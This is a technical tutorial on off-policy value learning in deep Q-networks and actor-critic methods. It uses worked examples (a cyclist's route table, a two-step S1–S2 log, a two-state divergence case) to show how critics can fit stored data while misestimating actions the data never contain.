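# Off-policy value learning in deep Q-networks and actor-critic methods: critic errors outside the visited data

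## How a critic learns from stored experience

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that acts in an environment, learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Many of its algorithms train a critic, a function that estimates how much reward will follow a given action in a given situation. The critic is now usually a neural network. In a deep Q-network (DQN), the design that learned to play Atari video games in the 2010s, the agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. Actor-critic methods, common in robotics, add a second network, the actor, and train it to choose actions with high estimates.

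Deep Q-networks and actor-critic methods can both learn off-policy, from stored experience gathered by earlier versions of the agent or by another controller, so they need to collect much less new data. But the critic also estimates the value of situations and actions that the stored experience does not contain, and both training and behaviour rely on those estimates.

### States, rewards and values

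A cyclist choosing a route to work faces a small reinforcement learning problem. The state $s$ is the information relevant to the next decision, here the cyclist's location. The action $a$ is the road to take from there. Each action brings a reward $r$, for example minus the minutes spent on that stretch of road, and leads to a next state $s'$. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing an action in each state, either with certainty ("always the ring road from the bridge") or with a probability for each action.

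The return is the sum of rewards from some moment on, with later rewards scaled down by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$R = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a minute lost on the next stretch counts as 0.9 of a minute, and a minute lost on the stretch after that as 0.81. The value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. Since a return is one reward plus the discounted return that follows it, values at successive steps obey the Bellman equation:

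$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{r,s'}\big[\,r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}[Q^\pi(s',a')]\,\big]$$

The classical way to use the Bellman equation is policy iteration, which alternates between two steps (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026, *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*). Policy evaluation solves the equation for the current policy. Policy improvement then switches the policy, in every state, to the action with the highest value. Repeating these steps leads to an optimal policy, but evaluation needs the probabilities of every transition, and a learning agent has only the transitions it has seen. Dynamic programming sweeps across all states and actions, while reinforcement learning reduces the error only at the state-action pair it has just sampled (Rawat, 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*).

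Q-learning, an algorithm from 1989, is the best-known sampled method. After a transition from $s$ to $s'$ it makes the update

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The quantity $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ is the target, and the whole bracket is the temporal-difference error, or TD error. Using the current estimate at $s'$ to build the target for $s$ is called bootstrapping. It lets the agent learn from each step without waiting for the end of the episode, at the price that a mistake in the estimate at $s'$ passes into the estimate at $s$.

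Suppose the cyclist keeps a table of estimates and a diary of rides. One entry records a five-minute ride along the High Street from the house to the bridge, so $r = -5$. At the bridge, the table lists $-10$ for the ring road and $-8$ for the towpath. The target for "High Street from the house" is $-5 + 0.9 \times (-8) = -12.2$. If the old estimate was $-14$, the TD error is 1.8, and a step size of 0.5 moves the estimate to $-13.1$.

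Suppose the ring road figure is based on fifty rides, while the $-8$ for the towpath is a guess about a path the cyclist has never ridden. The towpath actually floods, and its value is $-20$. The ring road is then the better choice, so the best achievable value for the High Street is $-5 + 0.9 \times (-10) = -14$, exactly the old estimate. The update made that estimate wrong, even though the ride was recorded correctly, because it used the guessed value of an action that appears nowhere in the diary.

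### Learning about one policy from another's data

The behaviour policy gathers the data, and the target policy is the one whose value the critic is meant to estimate. The two are the same in on-policy learning but may differ in off-policy learning. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000) note in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* that off-policy algorithms may update on "hypothetical actions", meaning actions other than those the agent executed. Q-learning does this by taking the maximum over next actions. Sarsa, its on-policy relative, computes the target from the next action the agent took. If the cyclist went on from the bridge by the ring road, the Sarsa target is $-5 + 0.9 \times (-10) = -14$, whatever the estimate for the towpath.

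A critic can learn from old transitions after the policy has changed because, once $s$ and $a$ are fixed, the reward and the next state depend only on the environment. In the Bellman equation's target, only the next action $a'$ depends on the policy, and the algorithm can recompute it each time it replays the transition. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015) explains this for a deterministic target policy.

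The argument covers only pairs that the data contain. The convergence guarantee for Q-learning accordingly assumes that the agent keeps trying every action in every state and stores each value separately, as in a table. Under these conditions, the estimates converge to the optimal values with probability 1. A deep Q-network meets neither condition. Its agent never visits most states, and its critic's estimates all share the same network weights, so an update at one pair also shifts the estimates at others.

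Practitioners reuse stored data despite its drawbacks because fresh data are hard to collect. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) notes that on-policy methods such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) need new samples for nearly every policy update. With the paper's off-policy method, a small four-legged robot learned to walk in the real world from 160,000 steps, about two hours of training. A robotic hand learned to turn a valve in three hours when the network received the valve's position directly, compared with 7.4 hours in an earlier report for PPO on the same task.

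### The DQN loop

DQN does Q-learning using a neural network $Q_\theta$ with weights $\theta$, and adds a replay buffer and a target network. It repeats the following steps.

1. In the current state, take a random action with a small probability $\varepsilon$. Otherwise take the action with the highest $Q_\theta(s,a)$. This rule goes by the name epsilon-greedy.
2. Observe the reward and the next state, and store the transition $(s,a,r,s')$ in the replay buffer, a memory that drops its oldest entries when full.
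3. Draw a small batch of transitions at random from the buffer.
4. For each one compute the target $y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\theta'}(s',a')$. The weights $\theta'$ belong to the target network, a delayed copy of the critic. If the episode ended at $s'$, the target is just $r$.
5. Adjust $\theta$ by a gradient step that shrinks the average of $(y - Q_\theta(s,a))^2$ over the batch.
6. Every so often, copy $\theta$ into $\theta'$.

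In step 1, the critic's estimates determine what data arrive next, and in step 4 they form the targets through the delayed copy.

Consecutive moments of a game are closely correlated, but most optimisation methods for neural networks assume independent samples. Drawing transitions at random from a large replay buffer breaks up this correlation, and each transition can be used in many updates. The target network is needed because, if the same weights produced both the estimate and the target, each update would also move the target, and training could diverge. Freezing the target for a while makes step 5 resemble ordinary supervised learning, in which a network fits fixed answers.

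In February 2015, a result from DQN changed the minds of researchers, who had generally believed that large nonlinear networks were too unstable for learning values. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reports that one network architecture with one set of tuning parameters, given only screen pixels, the available actions and the score, beat previous machine learning methods in 43 of 49 Atari games. In more than half of the games, it performed at over 75% of the level of a professional human tester. Switching off replay made performance much worse.

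Later work on continuous control supports the use of a target network. When Lillicrap and colleagues removed it from their algorithm, learning was very poor in many environments. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, investigated why by varying how fast the target network followed the critic on a simulated one-legged hopper. With a fixed policy, the value estimates settled similarly at every speed, even with no delay. When the policy kept learning from the critic, fast-moving targets made the estimates diverge wildly. This small demonstration in one environment suggests that the instability came less from bootstrapping alone than from combining it with a policy that keeps adapting to the critic's current estimates.

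Neither a replay buffer nor a target network supplies information about actions the agent has not tried. The buffer only repeats stored experience, and the target network keeps an estimate, such as the cyclist's guess about the towpath, steady for a while without correcting it.

### Actor-critic loops for continuous actions

DQN maximizes over all actions in steps 1 and 4. This is easy with a handful of joystick moves, because the network can output a value for each. A robot arm with seven joints would have $3^7 = 2187$ possible actions even if each joint had only three settings, and real torques vary continuously. Searching for the best action at every step would be too slow.

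The deep deterministic policy gradient algorithm (DDPG) of Lillicrap and colleagues hands the search to an actor $\mu_\phi(s)$, a network with weights $\phi$ that outputs one action for each state. The agent acts with $\mu_\phi(s)$ plus random noise for exploration, and stores and samples transitions as in DQN. The critic's target becomes

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q_{\theta'}(s', \mu_{\phi'}(s'))$$

with delayed copies of both networks. In place of occasional wholesale copying, the target weights drift towards the live ones at every update, $\theta' \leftarrow \tau\theta + (1-\tau)\theta'$, with $\tau$ much smaller than 1. The actor then takes a gradient step that raises the critic's rating of its own actions:

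$$\nabla_\phi J \approx \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\text{buffer}}\Big[\nabla_a Q_\theta(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu_\phi(s)}\;\nabla_\phi\,\mu_\phi(s)\Big]$$

This is the chain rule. The factor $\nabla_a Q_\theta$ gives the direction in which a small change of action would raise the critic's estimate, and $\nabla_\phi\,\mu_\phi$ converts that direction into a change of the actor's weights. The states in the average come from the buffer, which older policies filled, but the current actor computes the action at each state, so its update does not use the recorded actions.

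So the actor depends on how the critic's value estimate changes with the action, as well as on the estimate itself. In a continuous task, the agent hardly ever returns to exactly the same state, so the buffer typically holds one action per state. The network infers from similar states how the value would change with a slightly different action. DQN compares estimates for a fixed list of actions, while DDPG updates its actor using the critic's gradient, which depends on how the network interpolates between data points.

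The loop is still in use more than a decade later. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026) uses the same DDPG updates with $\tau = 0.005$ and Gaussian exploration noise for a simulated underwater robot that follows pipelines.

Twin delayed DDPG (TD3), proposed by Fujimoto and colleagues, keeps this structure and makes three changes. It trains two critics and uses the smaller of their estimates in the target to reduce overestimation. It adds small, clipped noise to the target actor's action, so that the target reflects nearby actions and a narrow spike in the critic's estimates affects it less. It also updates the actor and the target networks once for every two critic updates, which gives the critic's errors some time to shrink before each actor update.

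Soft actor-critic (SAC), which Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, introduced at about the same time, has an actor that outputs a probability distribution over actions. It maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. The measure of randomness is entropy, the average of $-\log\pi(a|s)$, which is large when the policy spreads its probability widely. A temperature $\alpha$ sets the weight of the bonus. In the later version of the algorithm the critic's target is

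$$y = r + \gamma\Big[\min_{i=1,2} Q_{\theta'_i}(s',a') - \alpha\log\pi_\phi(a'|s')\Big], \qquad a'\sim\pi_\phi(\cdot|s')$$

and the actor minimises the average of $\alpha\log\pi_\phi(a|s) - Q_\theta(s,a)$, again over states from the buffer and actions that it samples afresh. To get a gradient through the sampling, SAC writes each action as a function of the state and an independent noise variable, and differentiates through that function, so the critic's slope steers this actor too. Haarnoja and colleagues also made the temperature adjust itself: it falls when the policy is more random than a chosen level and rises when it is less so. With $\alpha$ at zero the ordinary objective returns. Anyone who checks a SAC critic against observed returns has to remember that its estimates include the future entropy bonuses, so rewards alone are the wrong yardstick.

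| | DQN | DDPG | TD3 | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next action in the target | Highest-rated of all actions | Target actor's action | Target actor's action plus clipped noise | Fresh sample from the current actor |
| Estimate in the target | One target critic | One target critic | Smaller of two target critics | Smaller of two target critics, plus entropy bonus |
| Exploration | Random action with probability $\varepsilon$ | Noise on the actor's action | Noise on the actor's action | The actor's own randomness |

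### Three sets of state-action pairs

In all four algorithms the next action in the target comes from the present critic or from an actor, current or slightly delayed, and never from the record. To see what follows, it helps to sort state-action pairs by where they lie:

- buffer pairs, which some past version of the agent tried and the buffer still holds;
- current-policy pairs, which the agent would meet if it ran its present policy now;
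- all remaining pairs, which are neither in the buffer nor on the present policy's path.

The state-action pairs in the buffer overlap, often heavily, with those the current policy would produce, because the newest data come from a nearly identical policy. Coverage means how well the data include the pairs that a given policy would encounter. In continuous spaces, exact matches are rare, so coverage depends on having data for nearby pairs.

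The training loss compares the critic's estimates with targets only at state-action pairs in the buffer. But computing a target requires an estimate for a stored next state paired with the current policy's action, and updating the actor requires one for a stored state paired with the current actor's action. These pairs of old states and new actions can easily be missing from the buffer. Suppose the cyclist now goes to work through a tunnel and no longer passes the bridge. Each replay of the old High Street ride still requires a value for the bridge, and the critic uses its estimate for the towpath because that is the highest there. No ride in the diary tests that estimate, and tomorrow's ride won't either, because it goes through the tunnel.

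The size of the resulting error has an exact expression. Let $\delta(s,a)$ be the expected TD error at a pair, target minus estimate, with the next action drawn from $\pi$ and the same critic on both sides. Substituting the Bellman relation into itself step after step, as Fujimoto and colleagues do, shows that the critic's estimate equals the expected discounted sum of rewards minus TD errors. Subtracting the true value leaves

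$$Q_\theta(s,a) - Q^\pi(s,a) = -\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\delta(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s,\,a_0=a\Big]$$

The left side is the value error, which is what a user cares about. The right side adds up the TD errors along the path $\pi$ would take from $(s,a)$. Training reduces TD errors at state-action pairs in the buffer. If the path leaves the buffer, the terms that matter most may come from pairs the critic never trained on.

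After enough replays, the cyclist's table settles on an estimate of $-12.2$ for the High Street, and the TD error on the recorded ride is zero. But a cyclist who sets out along the High Street and then follows the table at the bridge will take the flooded towpath, for a true value of $-5 + 0.9\times(-20) = -23$. The value error is 10.8, which comes entirely from a TD error of $-12$ at the towpath, discounted once.

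An on-policy critic largely avoids this problem because its data come from the current policy, so the next actions in its targets are ones the policy took. However, it trains only on the states and actions the current policy visits. It learns nothing new about actions the policy has dropped, and its data go stale soon after the policy changes. An off-policy critic trains on older, broader data that cover many states the current policy no longer visits, but it has to estimate the value of the current policy's actions in old states where those actions may never have been tried.

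The age and variety of the data a critic learns from depend on the replay buffer. In the TD3 experiments, the buffer held the agent's entire history of up to a million steps, and each update drew 100 transitions from it uniformly. Near the end of a run, about half of every batch dated from the first half of training. On two of the tasks, a purely exploratory policy took the first 10,000 steps, and about one transition in a hundred came from those steps. The target for each of these early transitions paired an old next state with the action the late actor chose for it. Fujimoto and colleagues state that a gradient step on such a batch gives no guarantee about the size of errors outside it. They also describe a feedback loop in which a faulty critic can assign a high value to a poor action, the actor shifts towards that action, and the next round of policy updates reinforces it.

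## How a critic can fit its data and still be wrong

For one stored transition, the critic's target combines recorded quantities with a guess:

$$y \;=\; \underbrace{r}_{\text{recorded}} \;+\; \gamma\;\underbrace{Q_{\theta'}\big(\overbrace{s'}^{\text{recorded}},\;\overbrace{a'}^{\text{target policy's choice}}\big)}_{\text{the critic's own estimate}}$$

If no stored transition starts with $a'$ in $s'$, nothing in the data bears directly on that guess.

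*MAD-TD* (Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues, 2024) points out that this can happen even when the buffer holds complete runs of both the old policy and the new one. The new policy's run may never reach $s'$, as with the cyclist who now takes the tunnel.

### Zero TD error, wrong value

Suppose an episode has at most two decisions and the discount factor is 0.9. In state S1, action $a$ brings no reward and leads to S2. In S2, action L ends the episode with reward 1, and action R ends it with reward 0. The log contains $a$ and L but not R, and the critic happens to assign R a value of 5.

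| Pair | In the log | Critic's estimate | TD error | True optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1, $a$ | Yes | 4.5 | 0 | 0.9 |
| S2, L | Yes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| S2, R | No | 5 | −5, but no update computes it | 0 |

Training on L moves its estimate to 1. The Q-learning target for $a$ is $0 + 0.9 \times \max(1, 5) = 4.5$, and the estimate at S1 settles there. The TD error is now zero on all logged data, but the estimate at S1 is five times the true optimal value of 0.9. An agent that chose actions using this critic would choose R at S2 and earn nothing, so its policy's value from S1 is 0.

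More copies of the same two transitions would not help, because they produce the same targets. Values other than 4.5 also fit these data. If the critic's estimate $x$ for R is above 1, then $Q(\text{S1},a) = 0.9x$ has zero TD error. If $x$ is below 1, the maximum picks L and the estimate at S1 is correct, however wrong $x$ may be. The critic can also fit the data when it underestimates R. If R's true reward were 3 and the critic's estimate for it were 0, the estimate at S1 would settle at 0.9, although the best achievable value would be 2.7.

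The error is smaller for a policy that takes R only sometimes. If the policy takes R with probability $p$, its estimated value at S1 settles at $0.9(1 - p + 5p)$, which is $4.5p$ above the true value. At $p = 0.1$, the error is 0.45. An agent free to act would soon try R and correct the estimate using the reward it received, but the error persists when training uses a fixed log, because no new data is added.

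### TD error and value error

Researchers can measure the TD error during training, but they usually cannot compute the value error because the true values are unknown. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons why a low TD error does not imply a low value error, one of which applies even when no data are missing.

Write $\Delta(s,a)$ for the value error and, as before, $\delta(s,a)$ for the expected TD error, target minus estimate. Subtracting the Bellman equation for the true values gives

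$$\delta(s,a) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s',\,a'\sim\pi}\big[\Delta(s',a')\big] - \Delta(s,a)$$

If the critic is too high both now and at the next step, the two errors largely cancel in the TD error. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a critic that is 100 too high everywhere has a TD error of size 1 at every state-action pair. A critic that is off by 1 at every pair, upwards or downwards at random, has the same expected absolute TD error, although it is a hundred times closer to the truth.

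The general relation, with the maxima taken over all state-action pairs, is

$$\frac{\max|\delta|}{1+\gamma} \;\le\; \max|\Delta| \;\le\; \frac{\max|\delta|}{1-\gamma}$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$ the largest value error can be anything from about half the largest TD error to 100 times it.

When transitions are missing from the log, even a TD error of exactly zero on the logged data does not guarantee that the critic is accurate. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the target policy can get from a logged state-action pair to one outside the log. The data do not constrain the estimate at the missing pair, so it can take whatever value makes the logged TD errors zero, as in the S1–S2 critic. Any measure computed from an incomplete log alone will therefore fail in some cases.

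Their experiments show both problems in simulated robots. The target policy came from a fully trained TD3 agent, and noisier versions of that policy gathered the data. At noise level 0.5, half of the actions were uniformly random, and the rest carried Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. Running the target policy in the simulator supplied the true values. Two training methods competed:

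- Bellman residual minimisation (BRM) adjusts the estimates on both sides of the TD error to close the gap.
- Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) holds the next-state estimate fixed for a while and adjusts only the present one, as DQN does with its target network.

The table gives the mean squared TD error and, beside it, the absolute value error as a fraction of the average true value.

| Task and data | BRM, TD error | BRM, value error | FQE, TD error | FQE, value error |
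|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, target policy's own data | 0.96 | 0.03 | 38.96 | 0.03 |
| HalfCheetah, noise 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144.04 | 0.25 |
| Humanoid, target policy's own data | 1.11 | 0.06 | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| Humanoid, noise 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

On HalfCheetah, switching to noisy data cut the TD error of Bellman residual minimization (BRM) by a factor of ten but raised its value error from 3% to 50%. Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) ended with a TD error 1,600 times as large as BRM's but half the value error. BRM can reduce its loss by changing its value estimate for the next state-action pair, and if that pair is missing from the data, nothing constrains the estimate to be correct.

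The critics in DQN, TD3 and SAC resemble FQE, but this is only partly reassuring because FQE's value error on HalfCheetah still grew eightfold. FQE's accuracy depends on how accurately the network estimates the values of missing pairs during training. Fujimoto and colleagues show that one round of FQE is sure to reduce the largest value error on the data if $\gamma$ times the expected value error at the next pairs is smaller than that largest error. In the S1–S2 example, the value error at R is 5 for the policy that takes R, so the discounted error is $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$. If the estimate at S1 starts at 10, where the true value is 0, one round improves it to 4.5. After that, the condition fails and the estimate stops improving.

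TD error did correlate strongly with value error when the researchers compared critics trained by the same method on data from the target policy itself. In that setting, a falling TD error is some evidence that the critic is becoming more accurate, but comparing TD errors between algorithms or between off-policy datasets is not a reliable way to tell which critic is more accurate.

A high loss also doesn't necessarily mean that the critic is wrong. The simulators in these experiments are deterministic, but in a random environment the squared TD error also includes the variance of the target, as Kang (2026) explains in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*. Suppose an action ends the episode and gives a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability. The correct estimate is 1, and a critic with that estimate has a squared TD error of 1 on every such transition.

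### What coverage guarantees

The S1–S2 log lacks a pair altogether. More often a pair is merely rare, and then it is possible to bound the damage. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the share of the data at a pair, and $d^\pi(s,a)$ the share of its time that policy $\pi$ spends there, with later steps discounted. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* defines the coverage coefficient $C^\pi$ as the smallest number for which $d^\pi(s,a) \le C^\pi \mu(s,a)$ at every pair (*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) calls it single-policy concentrability). It is the largest density ratio between the policy and the data. For any error $e(s,a)$ that is never negative,

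$$\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[e] = \sum_{s,a} \frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}\,\mu(s,a)\,e(s,a) \;\le\; C^\pi\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[e]$$

If the policy visits some state-action pairs up to 100 times as often as they appear in the data, a critic with a mean error of 0.01 on the data can have a mean error as high as 1.0 under the policy. The error reaches this limit if, for example, one pair makes up 0.5% of the data and half of the policy's visits, and the critic has an error of 2 on that pair and none elsewhere.

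If $e$ is the absolute TD error, the value error at the start can reach $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the mean of $e$ along the policy's path, because TD errors accumulate along that path. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and a ratio $d^\pi/\mu$ of 100, a mean TD error of 0.01 on the data permits a value error of 100. A critic may do far better than these worst cases, but the data cannot guarantee it. For R in the S1–S2 example, $\mu$ is zero while $d^\pi$ is positive, so the ratio is infinite and the bound places no limit on the error.

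The algorithm determines which policy the data must cover. Bounding the ratio for all policies is a stricter requirement and needs highly exploratory data. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes covering only the optimal policy as a substantially weaker assumption. When the data come from a near-optimal expert, imitating the expert may be enough.

However, coverage of the optimal policy does not protect ordinary Q-learning. The S1–S2 log covers the optimal policy, $a$ followed by L, with a ratio close to 1, but Q-learning still produces a value of 4.5 because its target uses R. An algorithm can rely on this weaker kind of coverage only if it has a way to discount the estimates for unlogged actions. Otherwise, the data need to cover the policies that the critic evaluates during training.

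The density ratio can also be too pessimistic, since it ignores how the critic generalises. Zanette (2022), in *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, uses a coefficient that compares the mean squared Bellman error (the square of the expected TD error) under the policy with that on the data, taking the worst case only over functions the critic can represent:

$$C = \sup_{f\in\mathcal{F}} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}\big[(f - \mathcal{T}f)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[(f - \mathcal{T}f)^2\big]}$$

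Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of functions the critic can represent, and $\mathcal{T}f$ is the target that $f$ produces, averaged over next states and actions. This coefficient never exceeds the density ratio and can be much smaller. For example, a critic that had to give L and R the same estimate could not keep R at 5 after fitting L. Its estimate for R would be 1, which is still wrong but closer to the true value.

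Standard analyses assume Bellman completeness in addition to good coverage. Completeness means that the critic can represent the targets computed from any function it can represent. Zanette considers this unlikely to hold in practice and notes that, without it, the amount of data needed can grow exponentially even when the policy and the data differ only mildly. A larger set of functions reduces approximation error in ordinary statistics, but it can make completeness harder to satisfy because each added function brings a new target to represent. Zanette assumes only that the critic can represent the true value function, and treats the mismatch between functions and targets as another factor that multiplies the error, alongside poor coverage and the size of the function set.

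### Estimates that grow without limit

The wrong estimates described so far eventually settle, but under some conditions such estimates grow without limit. *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning* (Achiam, Knight and Abbeel, 2019) lists the three elements that together can allow this, known as the "deadly triad": bootstrapping, off-policy learning and function approximation, which means that estimates for different state-action pairs share weights.

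A two-state example shows how a critic can fit its data and still be wrong. State 1 leads to state 2, and state 2 leads back to itself. Every reward is zero, so every true value is zero. The critic multiplies a single weight $w$ by a fixed feature, which is 1 for state 1 and 2 for state 2, so its estimates are $w$ and $2w$. Setting $w = 0$ makes both estimates correct.

With discount 0.99 and step size 0.1, an update at state 1 gives

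$$w \leftarrow w + 0.1\,(0.99 \times 2w - w) \times 1 = 1.098\,w$$

The target exceeds the estimate, so the update raises $w$. This also raises the estimate at state 2, by twice as much, which raises the next target further. After 100 such updates, $w$ is more than 11,000 times its initial value.

An update at state 2 pulls the other way, though weakly:

$$w \leftarrow w + 0.1\,(0.99 \times 2w - 2w) \times 2 = 0.996\,w$$

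If a fraction $p$ of the updates fall on state 1, the average change in $w$ is proportional to $0.98p - 0.04(1-p)$. This is negative only when $p$ is below $0.04/1.02$, or about 3.9%. On-policy learning is safe for an agent that starts in state 1 and keeps going, because it visits state 1 once and then stays in state 2. If the updates come from a buffer that represents both states equally, $w$ diverges. It also diverges, though slowly, if the agent restarts in state 1 every 20 steps and the restart isn't treated as the end of an episode, because state 1 then gets 5% of the updates.

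Removing any part of the triad prevents divergence in this example. With a separate table entry for each state, an update at state 1 doesn't change the estimate for state 2, and state 2's own updates shrink that estimate to zero. If the targets were complete observed returns instead of bootstrapped estimates, they would all be zero and $w$ would shrink at every step.

A target network does not prevent this instability. If training freezes the targets, fits them as well as possible with equal weight on both states, and then refreshes them, each refresh multiplies $w$ by $0.99 \times 6/5 = 1.188$. The threshold for stability is again 3.9%. The instability arises because Bellman completeness fails. When the estimates are $(w, 2w)$, the targets are $(1.98w, 1.98w)$, and a single weight cannot produce two equal estimates unless both are zero.

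The best-known case is Baird's counterexample of 1995. In its usual textbook form, it has seven states, eight weights and no rewards. The target policy always moves to the seventh state, but all seven appear equally often in the data. The weights diverge even though the critic could represent the true values exactly.

A neural network's features change during training, so such calculations apply only approximately. Achiam and colleagues approximate the effect of a small update as linear and examine when the update is a contraction. A contraction always shrinks the largest gap between two value functions, so repeating it leads to a stable answer. The update at state 1 in the two-state example is far from a contraction, because it changes the estimate at state 2 more than the estimate at state 1 that it is meant to correct.

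### Old data and new actions

Each state in that example has only one action, so the divergence came entirely from how often each state appeared in the updates. In actor-critic training, the policy also changes while old data stay in the buffer. Voelcker and colleagues use a decomposition to isolate the effect of the changing policy.

They consider a critic with fixed features, $Q(s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top\theta$, and a buffer filled by policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n$. The following matrices describe the situation:

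- $D_i$ is diagonal and holds the discounted share of visits that policy $\pi_i$ made to each pair.
- $P$ holds the probabilities of moving from each pair to each next state.
- $\Pi_i$ and $\Pi$ hold the action probabilities of the old policy $\pi_i$ and of the current target policy.

The average update changes the weights at a rate of $-2\,\Phi K \Phi^\top \theta$ plus a constant that depends on the rewards, where $\Phi$ collects the features and $K = \sum_i D_i(I - \gamma P\Pi)$ is the key matrix. Learning is stable if $K$ is positive definite, which means that $u^\top K u > 0$ for every nonzero vector $u$. The updates then pull the weights back towards a fixed point from any direction. Adding and subtracting $\gamma P\Pi_i$ splits the matrix in two:

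$$K = \underbrace{\sum_i D_i\,(I - \gamma P\Pi_i)}_{\text{each old policy on its own data}} \;+\; \underbrace{\gamma\sum_i D_i P\,(\Pi_i - \Pi)}_{\text{gap between old and current policies}}$$

The left-hand sum is the key matrix of on-policy learning, with each old policy evaluated on the data it gathered. It is positive definite over the pairs that the old policies visited. The right-hand sum is zero if the policy has never changed. Otherwise it is not guaranteed to be positive definite, and it can outweigh the left-hand sum when the current policy prefers actions that the old ones rarely took.

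In a variant of the S1–S2 example, the critic has one weight, and its feature is 1 for the pair (S1, $a$), 1 for (S2, L) and 3 for (S2, R). The old policy took $a$ and then L, with discounted visits of 1 and 0.9, so R never appears in the data. If the target policy also takes L, the pull on the weight is $1 \times (1 - 0.9) + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.0$, and learning is stable. But whenever the weight is positive, the critic rates R above L, so a greedy target policy takes R. On the same data, the gap term is then $0.9 \times (1 - 3) = -1.8$, the total pull is $-0.8$, and the weight grows without limit.

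If the feature for R were 2, the total would be 0.1 and learning would remain stable, even though the data would still lack R. Stability depends on how strongly the critic's estimate for the missing action responds to training on the others. Features that generalise well can likewise keep learning stable when $K$ is not positive definite, so Voelcker and colleagues describe their condition as sufficient but not necessary.

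The decomposition also assumes that each old policy's data keep their natural proportions. The two-state example violates this assumption. State 1's discounted share is at most 1% under any start distribution, so a buffer in which its share is 50% doesn't match any policy's visits, and the guarantee for the left-hand sum no longer holds either.

### How often deep critics diverge

Deep Q-learning uses all three parts of the triad, yet it usually does not diverge. In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019) trained networks on eight small problems, such as grid mazes and a discretised pendulum, whose optimal values they could compute exactly. They counted a run as divergent if its estimates grew beyond ten times the optimal value, which happened in 0.9% of the experiments with function approximation. Divergence was also rare when they trained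 SAC on continuous control tasks. They cite concurrent work by van Hasselt and colleagues, who found that DQN variants rarely diverged without bound on Atari games.

Network size may be part of the explanation. Small networks in the study often settled on solutions much worse than the best they could represent, but large networks mostly did not. A large network can fit almost any set of targets, so Bellman completeness nearly holds for the targets that training produces, even if it fails in the theoretical worst case.

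The 0.9% figure provides little evidence about missing data, though. Fu and colleagues report it alongside experiments that computed exact targets for every state-action pair and weighted all pairs equally, so no data were missing. The criterion for divergence is also lenient. It would not count the estimate at S1 in the S1–S2 example, which is five times the optimal value and leads the agent to the wrong action.

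Fu and colleagues stated in their preprint that linear critics cannot diverge without bound if the data give every pair some weight. The two-state example contradicts this, because $w$ still grows by a factor of 1.188 per refresh with half of the weight on each state. In the main text of the published version, they refer instead to convergence guarantees whose error bounds worsen as a coverage coefficient grows, and this coefficient may be infinite in deterministic environments.

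Later experiments on harder tasks were less reassuring. Voelcker and colleagues trained agents to control simulated dogs and humanoids, with many updates per step of experience. When they ran SynthER, a method that adds transitions from a generative model to the buffer, its value estimates quickly diverged on every task it failed to learn. Their own TD3 agent, whose architecture included safeguards against divergence, severely overestimated values early in training and recovered slowly as new data arrived.

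## When the agent's behaviour corrects an error and when it preserves one

An agent that acts on its critic can collect the transition with R that is missing from the S1–S2 log, but whether it does depends on the direction of the critic's error.

As before, the agent is greedy, L gives a reward of 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. The table compares a critic that overestimates the value of R with one that underestimates it.

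| | R overrated | R underrated |
|---|---|---|
| Reward that R really pays | 0 | 3 |
| Critic's estimate for R | 5 | −1 |
| Greedy choice in S2 | R | L |
| TD error on the transition the agent then observes | −5 | 0 |
| Estimate for (S1, $a$) before the agent acts | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| Estimate for (S1, $a$) after it has acted and learned | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Best achievable value of (S1, $a$) | 0.9 | 2.7 |

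When R is overrated, the agent tries it and receives nothing. With a step size of 0.5, each try halves R's estimate, from 5 to 2.5, 1.25 and 0.625. After the third try, L has the higher estimate and the agent switches to it. Further updates then bring the estimate at S1 down to 0.9. R's estimate of 0.625 is still too high, but it no longer affects any choice or target. With a replay buffer, a single try can be enough to correct R's estimate, because training can replay that transition until the estimate reaches 0.

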